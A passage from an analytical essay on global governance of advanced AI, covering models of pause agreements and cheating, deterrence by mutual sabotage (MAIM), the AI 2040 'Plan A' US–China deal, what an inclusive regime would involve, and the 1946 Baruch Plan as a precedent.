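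Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so each country has less to gain by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. Unlike the other figures, the 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring marks the point where the model stops applying, because after that the example's 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, an agreement would need a window of almost 14 months, but only 12 are available on the first day.

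All these dates are illustrative, and month 18.9 is not a forecast even for Plan A, the proposed five-year pause that Gan uses as a test case. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, and he says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The direction of the result is more reliable, provided that chip stocks keep growing.

The example may also overstate the follower's weakness. The follower's own research amounts to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. A follower that got 41% of its initial progress by copying, instead of 81%, would catch up faster, and cooperation could hold only until month 2.5. Applying the model to China requires knowing how much Chinese companies depend on American work, which is hard to measure.

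However, Gan counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In his calibration, a leader that waited out all 36 months and then restarted would still be the first to surpass human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If all that mattered was who reached that level first, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

The threat to restart the race also has to be believable, and extreme danger can undermine it. The wider model puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% in a race and 2.3% with a full pause. If these figures replace the milder ones in the example, a leader that caught its rival cheating early on would rather keep waiting than race, so the rival could cheat without fear of a response. Cooperation becomes possible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race more survivable, and ends in month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe may therefore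 not always make agreement easier.

The model omits two of the difficulties with real inspections. It assumes that every finding is true, and it counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the damage from exposed secrets. If governments judge that damage to be as large as the cost of the inspections, the total doubles, and in the example they would never sign.

Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. Good monitoring therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Governments must also act on the breaches they find. In the example, cooperation stops being feasible about four months earlier for each month that a government takes to restart after discovering a breach.

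## Who would hold the power to stop development

In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating can only go back to racing, which punishes the rival but doesn't stop the forbidden project. Stabilisation requires someone who can stop such a project. The main candidates are one dominant state, rival states that threaten to disable each other's projects, and a coalition bound by an agreement.

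Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. They do not settle who that authority should be, but it could be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could also allow its holder to stop only some activities, or to stop them only for a time.

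"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" compares four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", states jointly build the means to stop AI development and eventually use it. In the "US National Project", the United States races to superintelligence and tries to gain control of AI worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", great powers are in a standoff, keeping AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present situation, in which companies control development and nobody can stop them all.

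| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a lasting global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and those in the top row make that option look better than it is because they assume states have already built the switch. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately, as a drawback. If negotiations failed, the world would end up in one of the scenarios in the other three rows.

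### One dominant state

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could shut down every rival project without anyone else's consent. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a dominant power could in theory meet the need for global governance even without full legitimacy.

Barnett and Scher describe how the United States might try to gain the power to stop development, drawing on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and on Dario Amodei. The government would help American companies guard their secrets and restrict exports, then become heavily involved in AI development. It would use AI to automate AI research, reach superintelligence first, and either crush competing projects or force other countries into an American-led regime.

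The United States has a strong starting position, since almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Its lead over China is still short, at six to seven months by ChinaTalk's estimate.

Barnett and Scher list seven hurdles the project would have to clear. It must stay ahead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits of hardware or software, keep control of its AI, turn better AI into dominance, and prevent a power grab at home. If the hurdles were independent and the project had an 80% chance of clearing each, its chance of clearing all seven would be about 21%. At 90% each, it would be 48%. A longer lead would make several hurdles easier, so they are not really independent, but a plan that must clear all seven is fragile even if each one looks manageable.

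Another problem is that a state on this path gains the power to stop dangerous AI by building it, so it has that power only after the most dangerous part of the race. If the main risk is losing control of the first superintelligence, what its owner might do afterwards offers no protection.

Supporters can reply that a lead is useful long before it amounts to dominance. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without other countries' permission. Anthropic similarly argues for staying ahead by limiting China's access to chips, though it has a commercial interest in holding back its competitors. Barnett and Scher accept that with a large enough lead the United States could pause alone for a while. It could use the time to negotiate, and the sacrifice would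 show that it meant what it said about the danger.

A centralised project might be able to stop more easily than several competing companies could. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a project should continually assess whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and keep the option of abandoning rapid development if it is not. The project would also need strict reporting rules so that bad news reached the people in charge.

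This reply is sound, but it supports a pause rather than dominance. A government can use its lead to pause or to pull further ahead, but not both at once. If its lead is several months, the pause has to end in an agreement, or its rivals will catch up.

### Rivals who can disable each other's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a version of stabilisation with no central authority. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing the data centre. Each state would expect this response and so be deterred from trying.

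To keep the standoff stable, the strategy would have states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them. It would also keep AI chips away from terrorists, because a threat against governments does not deter a group that has no large data centre to lose.

As Barnett and Scher point out, states have to detect a dangerous project and disable it before its owner can gain a decisive advantage. Suppose spies need three months to notice the project, leaders one month to decide and saboteurs one month to act. Those five months are short enough to stop an owner who needs six months, but not one who needs four. Anything that speeds up AI research therefore weakens the threat of sabotage. The project's security also has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop criminals from stealing a model but weak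 enough for a foreign government to monitor the project and disable it.

Data centres currently look fragile. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report on an attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The details have been withheld, so outsiders can't check the claim. According to the report, China would probably also delay deliveries of the parts needed for repairs.

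However, a year-long outage would only delay development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that deterrence would halt AI permanently, even if it held back the most advanced systems for a while. They also see a danger in better security, because if a project became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, and a crisis could escalate quickly. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacks on nuclear-armed rivals also make the threat less believable.

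Gradual progress makes this worse, because a state could improve its AI in many small steps, none of which is worth a war, and pass the dangerous level without making an obvious dash. The rivals would have to agree beforehand on which step goes too far and be able to recognise it from outside, which would amount to negotiating something close to a treaty.

The best argument for MAIM is that it needs little cooperation. The weaknesses it exploits already exist, and governments may threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. Despite their doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still count deterrence among the promising strategies, especially if there were good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. Unlike a race, deterrence slows both sides. Barnett and Scher add that states might need to coordinate a good deal to see and disable each other's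 projects reliably, and could end up with something like the Off Switch. MAIM makes more sense as a temporary measure, while states build something better, than as a permanent arrangement.

### A coalition bound by agreement

In a coalition, states accept the same limits, check each other and act together against violators. The November 2025 draft treaty takes this approach. In July 2026, Scher and colleagues still thought it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately. They accept that it would give up the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would cost industry and investors money, but they consider this better than the risks of a race.

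The most detailed alternative is Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a scenario that runs to 2040 and is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the writing, gives the main steps:

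| Period | What governments do |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States proposes joint regulation and China accepts. They take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable AI in these data centres, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. |
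| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Closely guarded AI systems work on how to make superintelligence safe. |
| Around 2040 | Once people are very confident in the AI, they give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear war. People still run day-to-day policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, or much later if the AI advises waiting. |

For most of Plan A, the two governments therefore continue development as fast as they think is safe, because they expect any agreement to fail if it lasts too long. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden projects also get harder to catch in time as chips and algorithms improve, much as in Gan's model.

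#### What Plan A assumes

The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. On this account, China would agree to an enforced tie because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so a tie would improve its position. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning a tie would be a loss for the United States. Why the United States would accept one is harder to explain, and the scenario does so by assuming that the American president is wise.

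Technology is a smaller obstacle. Astral Codex Ten says that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the proposal, puts the cost of the initial hardware at several billion dollars and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1% to 1%.

Auditors would also have to find nearly all the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5%, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In its example of a secret Chinese programme, the hidden stock is equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million, so the programme falls far behind. The estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about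 covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

#### What happens if the deal collapses

By the 2030s, the world would have far more chips than today, and if the agreement broke down, everyone could use them to race. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this race would be much faster than the one the agreement had prevented. Someone who thinks the present course is 99% likely to end in extinction loses little by taking that chance. But if the risk is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept AI from improving itself rapidly, Plan A would remove that shortage and could make a catastrophe much more likely.

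The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would hold kill switches for the other's newest computers, or each would put its own in a third country, where the other could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Zvi calls this a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The coalition would still depend on deterrence, but states would have chosen the targets for that purpose and could destroy them at much less risk.

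Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms, and the coalition then bans the ones it considers too dangerous. The banned methods would still be known, and *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a defector could put them all to use almost at once. If the defector had kept a few hidden chips, it would get much more out of them than anyone could today.

Others doubt that the plan is politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A has America suddenly commanding its industry as China does, and China becoming as open to auditors as America. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds much detail about making compute visible but no real procedures for making decisions. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. It is unclear who would decide if Chinese auditors called an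 odd reading evidence of cheating and the Americans called it an accounting error.

The United States could test one of these doubts by regulating its own companies first, which would show whether it can control them before any deal depends on it. Astral Codex Ten defends the plan more generally, arguing that critics should say what they expect governments to do in a crisis instead, and whether it would turn out better. This is a fair demand of people who prefer the present course, but a weaker answer to those who want an agreement that involves fewer chips.

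### Enforcement against outsiders and violators

Every coalition needs a way to deal with states that refuse to join or that break the rules. The mildest tool is to stop selling them chips. The United States has already tried to use chips to shape other countries' choices. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, a short-lived American rule of 2025 capped exports to a middle tier of countries and offered easier access to those that aligned with American standards. The rule put pressure on these countries only because China could not yet supply enough chips of its own.

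Refusing to sell a state more chips does little about those it already has. If a fifth of them wore out each year, a site with 100,000 would have 80,000 after twelve months. But if algorithms became three times as efficient over the same period, those 80,000 could do what 240,000 could do before. The site could do less than before only if algorithms improved by less than 25% a year. Sellers would therefore do better to make inspection a condition of the sale, while the buyer still needs the chips.

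Sanctions on other trade can put pressure on a state that already has all the chips it wants. But they also hurt the countries that impose them, and they take time to work. A government that believes it is close to superintelligence may decide to endure them.

A state will stay out if it expects to gain more alone than it would lose through penalties and missed benefits, so benefits for members can also encourage states to join. Plan A offers other countries data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. These are useful incentives only if the coalition can withhold them from non-members. Astral Codex Ten also says that the AI would be available to everyone in the world, which would make access a weak reward for joining, though the data centres and the money might be stronger ones.

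Force, which can range from a remote shutdown to an air strike, is the last resort because it is the hardest measure to reverse. Barnett and Scher suggest that whenever the first monitors raise an alarm, a more expensive and reliable check should follow before force is used, such as sending inspectors or going through a data centre's logs. They also want governments to have back-channels ready for calming a crisis. Violence over a false alarm would badly damage the coalition, whose members joined partly to avoid a war.

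### A mid-sized state that refuses inspection

A state without nuclear weapons might turn inspectors away from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. That size is realistic. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* describes reports that the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 100,000 going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that a Gulf company would need about 400,000 H100s over two years to be on track for frontier-scale data centres.

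Satellites can easily find this site, so the dispute is over what it is doing. At full speed, it could reach the draft treaty's training cap in about three hours, and 860 times the cap in a hundred days. The government might be hiding a forbidden project or protecting military secrets, or it might suspect that the inspectors are spies.

A dominant state could disable the site at once, and the site's owner could not retaliate. But if the dominant state were wrong, nobody could overrule it. The United States has no such dominance today and would have to rely on its control of chips, which China could weaken by supplying its own. If American companies owned most of the chips at the site, Washington would have more leverage, but an attack would destroy American property. The smaller state could also ask why it should admit inspectors when nobody inspects the United States.

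Deterrence was designed for rivals of similar strength, and here it is one-sided. Either great power could probably sabotage the site, while its owner could do much less to theirs. The fear of sabotage might persuade the government to let inspectors in. If it still refused, the great powers would have to act without the information that MAIM depends on, and might wreck a harmless data centre. If the state were an ally of one of them, sabotage by the other could look like an attack on the ally's own AI programme. Even if the sabotage worked, the site might be running again within a year.

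A coalition has several steps between a complaint and an attack. It could offer the accused state inspectors from a neutral country, or begin with a power meter that shows whether a site is training AI without revealing what it is training. If the state still refused, members could stop deliveries of chips and spare parts, suspend its benefits and impose sanctions. A joint shutdown would come last. These steps all depend on the United States and China agreeing about the case, and one of them might prefer to protect an ally.

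How urgently they would have to act depends on the kind of agreement. Astral Codex Ten says that bringing in other countries isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. In Plan A's world of 200 million H100s, a site with 100,000 would have 0.05% of the total and would fall further behind as the permitted AI advanced. Under a halt at today's level, the same site could overtake everyone, because nobody else would be advancing. The draft treaty would therefore need a much faster response to a refusal than Plan A would, and it would have to specify in advance who gives the order.

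## What a deliberate and inclusive regime is and the case for one

Whoever gives the order to stop a dangerous AI project needs rules about when to give it, and states need a way to make and change those rules. Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime. In Stephen Krasner's standard definition from 1982, a regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which expectations converge in an area of international relations. Principles are shared beliefs, norms are general standards of conduct, rules are specific requirements, and procedures are how members make decisions together.

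A regime for advanced AI might start from the principle that AI nobody can control endangers everyone. The matching norm would be that no state builds such AI. One rule could be the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP on training, and a procedure would settle how members raise or lower the cap. A regime depends as much on what states expect of each other as on the text they sign, so a cap that each state expects the others to ignore would not create one.

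### What makes a regime deliberate

A choice about advanced AI is deliberate if people make it through a reasoned procedure before events settle it. If governments debate whether a company should publish a model's weights after it has already done so, the debate comes too late. If a president bans a training run overnight on a hunch, the decision comes in time but is not reasoned. States could also deliberately decide to build superintelligence, so a deliberate choice is not necessarily a cautious one.

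At present a few companies make most of these choices. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, that they decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. He also recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are uncertain, but harder to control later, when they are clearer. A regime cannot escape this dilemma, but its members can treat early rules as provisional and set dates for reviewing them, as Miotti proposed for his compute cap.

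Bostrom and colleagues also want the judgement to be wise, by which they mean reliably getting the most important things at least roughly right. This includes being able to change one's mind about fundamental questions. They want decision-makers to understand the technology well enough to follow a technical argument. Leaders who can't follow one have to treat AI as a black box and choose between experts whose conflicting verdicts they cannot assess.

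### Five meanings of "inclusive"

People who call for an inclusive regime may mean quite different things. Azerbaijan, for example, is far from the AI frontier and could gain any of the following without the others.

| Form of inclusion | What Azerbaijan or its people would gain |
|---|---|
| A seat | Its diplomats attend, speak and see the drafts |
| A vote | Its choice counts towards the result, but it may lose |
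| A veto | No decision passes without its consent |
| A share of benefits | Its people receive some of the wealth or services that AI produces |
| A voice for people | Citizens and campaigners can take part without going through their government |

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, gave every government an equal seat, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so governments do not vote on binding rules there. Plan A, by contrast, would give most countries a share of the wealth while the United States and China made the main decisions.

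A veto is the most demanding form. If each of 193 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it is only about 14%. A state could also use a veto to block a decision to build superintelligence, which would spare other people a risk, or to block a halt, which would expose them to one.

### World government, two-power deals and regime complexes

Members of an AI regime would accept joint decisions about advanced AI but continue to govern themselves in everything else, whereas a world government would rule over every area of policy. The regime might still need strong powers to inspect and stop advanced AI projects.

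A deal between the United States and China could have principles, rules and procedures, which would make it a regime. But it would be global only in its effects, because other countries would live with the results without having helped to decide them. It could grow into a global regime if countries that joined later could change its terms as well as accept them.

Most of what exists today is looser than either. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a regime complex as a set of overlapping arrangements with different members, functions and principles, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds, UN agencies, and coalitions of cities and banks. The Carnegie Endowment expects the same for AI and sees advantages in it, because different bodies can work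 on science, standards, sharing benefits and security at the same time, each with the members that suit its task, and can begin without a treaty.

The arrangement also leaves gaps and duplication, and a state that dislikes one body can go to another or set up a rival. Countries can tolerate this for many uses of AI, but it could make a halt fail, because a developer needs only one place where no limit applies. States could leave standards and benefits to a regime complex, but they would need a single set of rules on who may train the most dangerous systems.

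### Who takes part today

According to a widely repeated count, 7 of the UN's 193 member states have joined all seven of the leading initiatives on AI governance, while 118 have joined none. The count comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, which an advisory body published in September 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives the same count, and the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still presented the seven-country figure as current. The advisory body's draft slides, available from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, give the full distribution.

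| Initiatives joined, out of seven | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The seven states at the top are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, notes that these are the members of the G7, a group of wealthy industrial countries. Only G7 members can issue a G7 statement, so other states may have been unable to get the top score. The 118 at the bottom are mostly in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but nine of them ranked among the top 60 AI nations.

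The count measures only exclusion from selective groups, so it makes exclusion look more complete than it was. A state scored only if it had signed an initiative itself, and membership of the European Union or African Union was not enough. The advisory body also left out the UN's own documents, including a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted at the time. With that document in the sample, hardly any state would have scored zero.

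Signatures are only a rough guide to influence. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none had signed it by July 2025. Brazil and Egypt follow the OECD's AI principles, although neither is a member of the organisation.

Participation has widened since 2024. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed their own declaration on AI. The UN dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 members from every region followed in 2026. At the General Assembly that September, President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).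 These countries now have more opportunities to speak, but they still have no vote on whether a company may build superintelligence.

### People who bear the risk

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Whoever builds superintelligence exposes her to some risk of death without her consent, and fairness requires people who impose such a risk on others to give them something in return. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that she should get a share of the benefits if all goes well. Under their wider Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider paying people for the risk itself, especially where nobody could pay them for the harm because they would be dead.

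A calculation shows how large the share might have to be. Let p be the chance that the project kills her, L the value she puts on her life, and B a benefit she receives only if she survives. The gamble is fair to her only if (1 − p)B ≥ pL, so B must be at least pL/(1 − p). That minimum is a nineteenth of L at a 5% risk and all of L at 50%. Beyond some level of risk, no amount of money or medicine would be enough.

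Bostrom and colleagues argue only for a share of the benefits, but she seems to need a say as well. The calculation depends on estimates of p and L, and people who want to go ahead have an interest in choosing low figures for both, so it is hard to call the compensation fair if they set it themselves.

One difficulty is that people impose small risks on strangers all the time. Airlines do not ask permission from everyone who lives under a flight path. Bostrom and colleagues warn that making innovators pay for the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful work. The girl might also lose from a delay, if superintelligence would have cured a disease she later catches. The argument therefore shows that she has an interest in the decision, but not which way it should go. It is much stronger for a risk of extinction than for ordinary innovation, because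 nobody can move away from extinction or recover from it.

Some lawyers think the girl already has a claim. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine the human right to life with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against irreversible harm. They conclude that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, though they acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is disputed. Even if courts agreed, she would gain a right to protection but not a say in the decision.

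### Sharing as insurance

People who do not know who will win the race have a reason to agree in advance to share the prize if they are averse to risk, meaning that their first million matters more to them than their tenth. A common way to model this is to value an amount x at √x.

Suppose two countries compete for a prize of 100, and each values any share of it at the square root of its size. If their chances are even, racing is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each, while a guaranteed half is worth √50, or about 7.1. If one country has an 80% chance, racing is worth 8 to it and 2 to its rival. The favourite will then accept no less than 64, because √64 = 8, and the rival will accept anything above 4. They can still make a deal, but on much less equal terms. An equal split is therefore easiest to agree on while the outcome is still uncertain.

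This argument gives the contenders no selfish reason to insure a country with no chance of winning, because that country has nothing to put into the pool. The United States and China could insure each other and leave out Azerbaijan. The case for including Azerbaijan has to rest again on fairness, or on the trouble it might cause from outside.

Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument from wealth to power. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a good reason to guarantee everyone some basic rights. Rulers may be less cautious, though, and one who cares mainly about being ahead of his rivals will not be content with half the power.

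An insurance agreement also requires the winner to pay. Growth could make that cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy became 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would provide everyone alive with $40,000 a year. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. The agreement therefore needs enforcement that does not depend on the winner's goodwill, such as the power to stop a project before it wins. A global regime would rely on the stabilisation option for that power.

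### What more participants would know

No government knows how AI will affect everyone, so a regime that hears from more governments should overlook fewer of its effects. For example, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy includes environmental damage among its main categories of risk and raises the possibility that data centres will threaten water supplies. Okolo and Raji connect this emphasis with Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. People elsewhere might not have given environmental damage such priority.

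It is less clear that wider participation helps with the central question in a halt, whether a particular system is safe to build. Suppose three advisers each judge this correctly 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If they all reach the same view because they rely on the same company's safety tests, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If they judge independently but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Adding governments to a vote improves the decision only if they bring knowledge of their own.

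Even if participation does not improve the technical judgement, it can help the regime decide how much risk to accept, because that decision depends on people's interests and values. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether superintelligence might eventually make participation unnecessary by gathering the relevant knowledge and predicting people's preferences by itself. However, the regime would have to decide whether to build superintelligence before it could use it in this way.

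### Whether outsiders obey

If rules leave out some countries, developers can move there. Chesterman thinks the strongest argument for a global regime may be that nothing less would be effective, much as terrorists and hackers exploit the countries that monitor them least. This argument is persuasive for a halt if the countries left out could host a dangerous project.

Another argument for inclusion is that states obey rules more readily if they helped to write them. The evidence is mixed. Companies and governments far from Europe adapt to European Union laws they had no part in making, because they want access to its market. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect", and Okolo and Raji describe criticism that the imported rules often fit poorly with local conditions. Market access may be a weak inducement, though, to a government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and powerful,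 and it gives no reason to report a neighbour's secret data centre. Pakistan's remark about gatekeeping suggests that even countries that want AI to slow down would resent a halt imposed by the leading powers.

Widely accepted agreements can also impose only weak obligations. Nearly every state accepted UNESCO's recommendation, which is not binding. Chesterman points out that modern human rights law began similarly, with many participants and weak obligations that grew stronger over the twentieth century. There may not be time to strengthen AI obligations that gradually.

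### Do only a few states matter?

Critics can reply that inclusion is mostly symbolic, because a handful of countries have the AI chips and companies. According to the World Internet Conference, the richer countries of the Global North have 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Africa has less than 1%. If a halt began tomorrow, an agreement among the United States, China and the countries in the chip supply chain would cover most of the danger.

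This objection is strong against the compliance argument in the short run, but it weakens as chips spread and algorithms improve, because a country that is harmless today could then host a dangerous project. It does not answer the argument from risk. The girl in Azerbaijan is in danger precisely because her country has no influence over the project, so its weakness cannot be a reason to ignore her.

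Another version of the objection is that no government has enough power over technology companies. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to keeping their own laws on digital technology in line with human rights, but only called on technology companies to respect those rights. Chesterman takes this as a sign that it is hard to apply rules made by states to private firms. But governments that host or supply the companies do have power over them, as American export controls show, while most of the 118 states do not. Giving those states a seat will achieve little unless the host governments have bound themselves to enforce the regime's decisions.

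### Whom governments speak for

Giving Azerbaijan's government a vote does not give the girl one. Many governments do not hold free elections, and even elected ones may care more about their own companies than about a small chance of disaster. If each state has one vote, India's 1.4 billion people also have no more say than Tuvalu's roughly 10,000.

Some evidence suggests that governments and other groups want different things. Before the dialogue in Geneva, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The people and organisations who responded chose to do so, so the comparison does not show what the public thinks.

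Campaigners also want to be heard. In July 2026, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights and development (Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026)). Such groups can raise interests that a government would rather not mention, which is a good reason to listen to them. But nobody elected them, so the case for giving them a vote is weak.

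### A seat without influence

Representatives who cannot assess a frontier model have to take someone else's word for what it can do. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), writing from Southeast Asia, say policymakers there are struggling just to keep up with foreign technology and have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. They want trained regulators, testing tools and auditors to be the foundation of AI governance. Equipment alone is a serious obstacle. According to the World Internet Conference, AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones, relative to average incomes.

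Okolo and Raji add that it matters when a country joins the negotiations. A country that receives a finished text can only sign it or refuse, whereas one that helped start the negotiations may have decided what they were about. They want the countries that are now sidelined to originate agreements. By that standard, the number of signatures on a treaty is a poor measure of how inclusive it is.

The UN's scientific panel could narrow the gap in expertise. Its members serve independently of any government or company, and its preliminary report gave every delegation in Geneva the same evidence (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). Shared evidence helps small countries much more than large ones. But if most delegations rely on one panel, they will also share its mistakes and lose much of the benefit of judging independently. Countries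 would need to be able to commission a second opinion from experts with enough access to the models to dispute the panel's findings.

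## How a global regime could be built and take decisions

The closest precedent for a global regime on advanced AI is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up eventually if an international body took over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and a long arms race followed.

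### The Baruch Plan

The plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts had drafted for the State Department that March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the experts did not think inspections alone would stop a country from making bombs. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use. Countries could keep civilian power stations, and the Authority would supply the fuel.

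The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would inherit all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's proposal to put data centres in third countries has a similar purpose.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch revised it to return mining and refining to private companies. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, but Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which could include atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the UN Security Council veto on atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block a punishment.

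Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Since only the United States had any weapons to destroy, it was unlikely to agree. In December, Baruch's plan won ten votes out of twelve, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

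#### Why the Soviet Union refused

The first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet press was about the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would begin by opening its uranium resources to a survey, while the United States kept its bombs and could keep making more until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the plan partway through after giving up very little.

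Soviet officials also expected that the United States would in practice control an international authority, since it and its allies dominated the UN. They feared that inspectors would identify targets for an attack. In any case, Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control.

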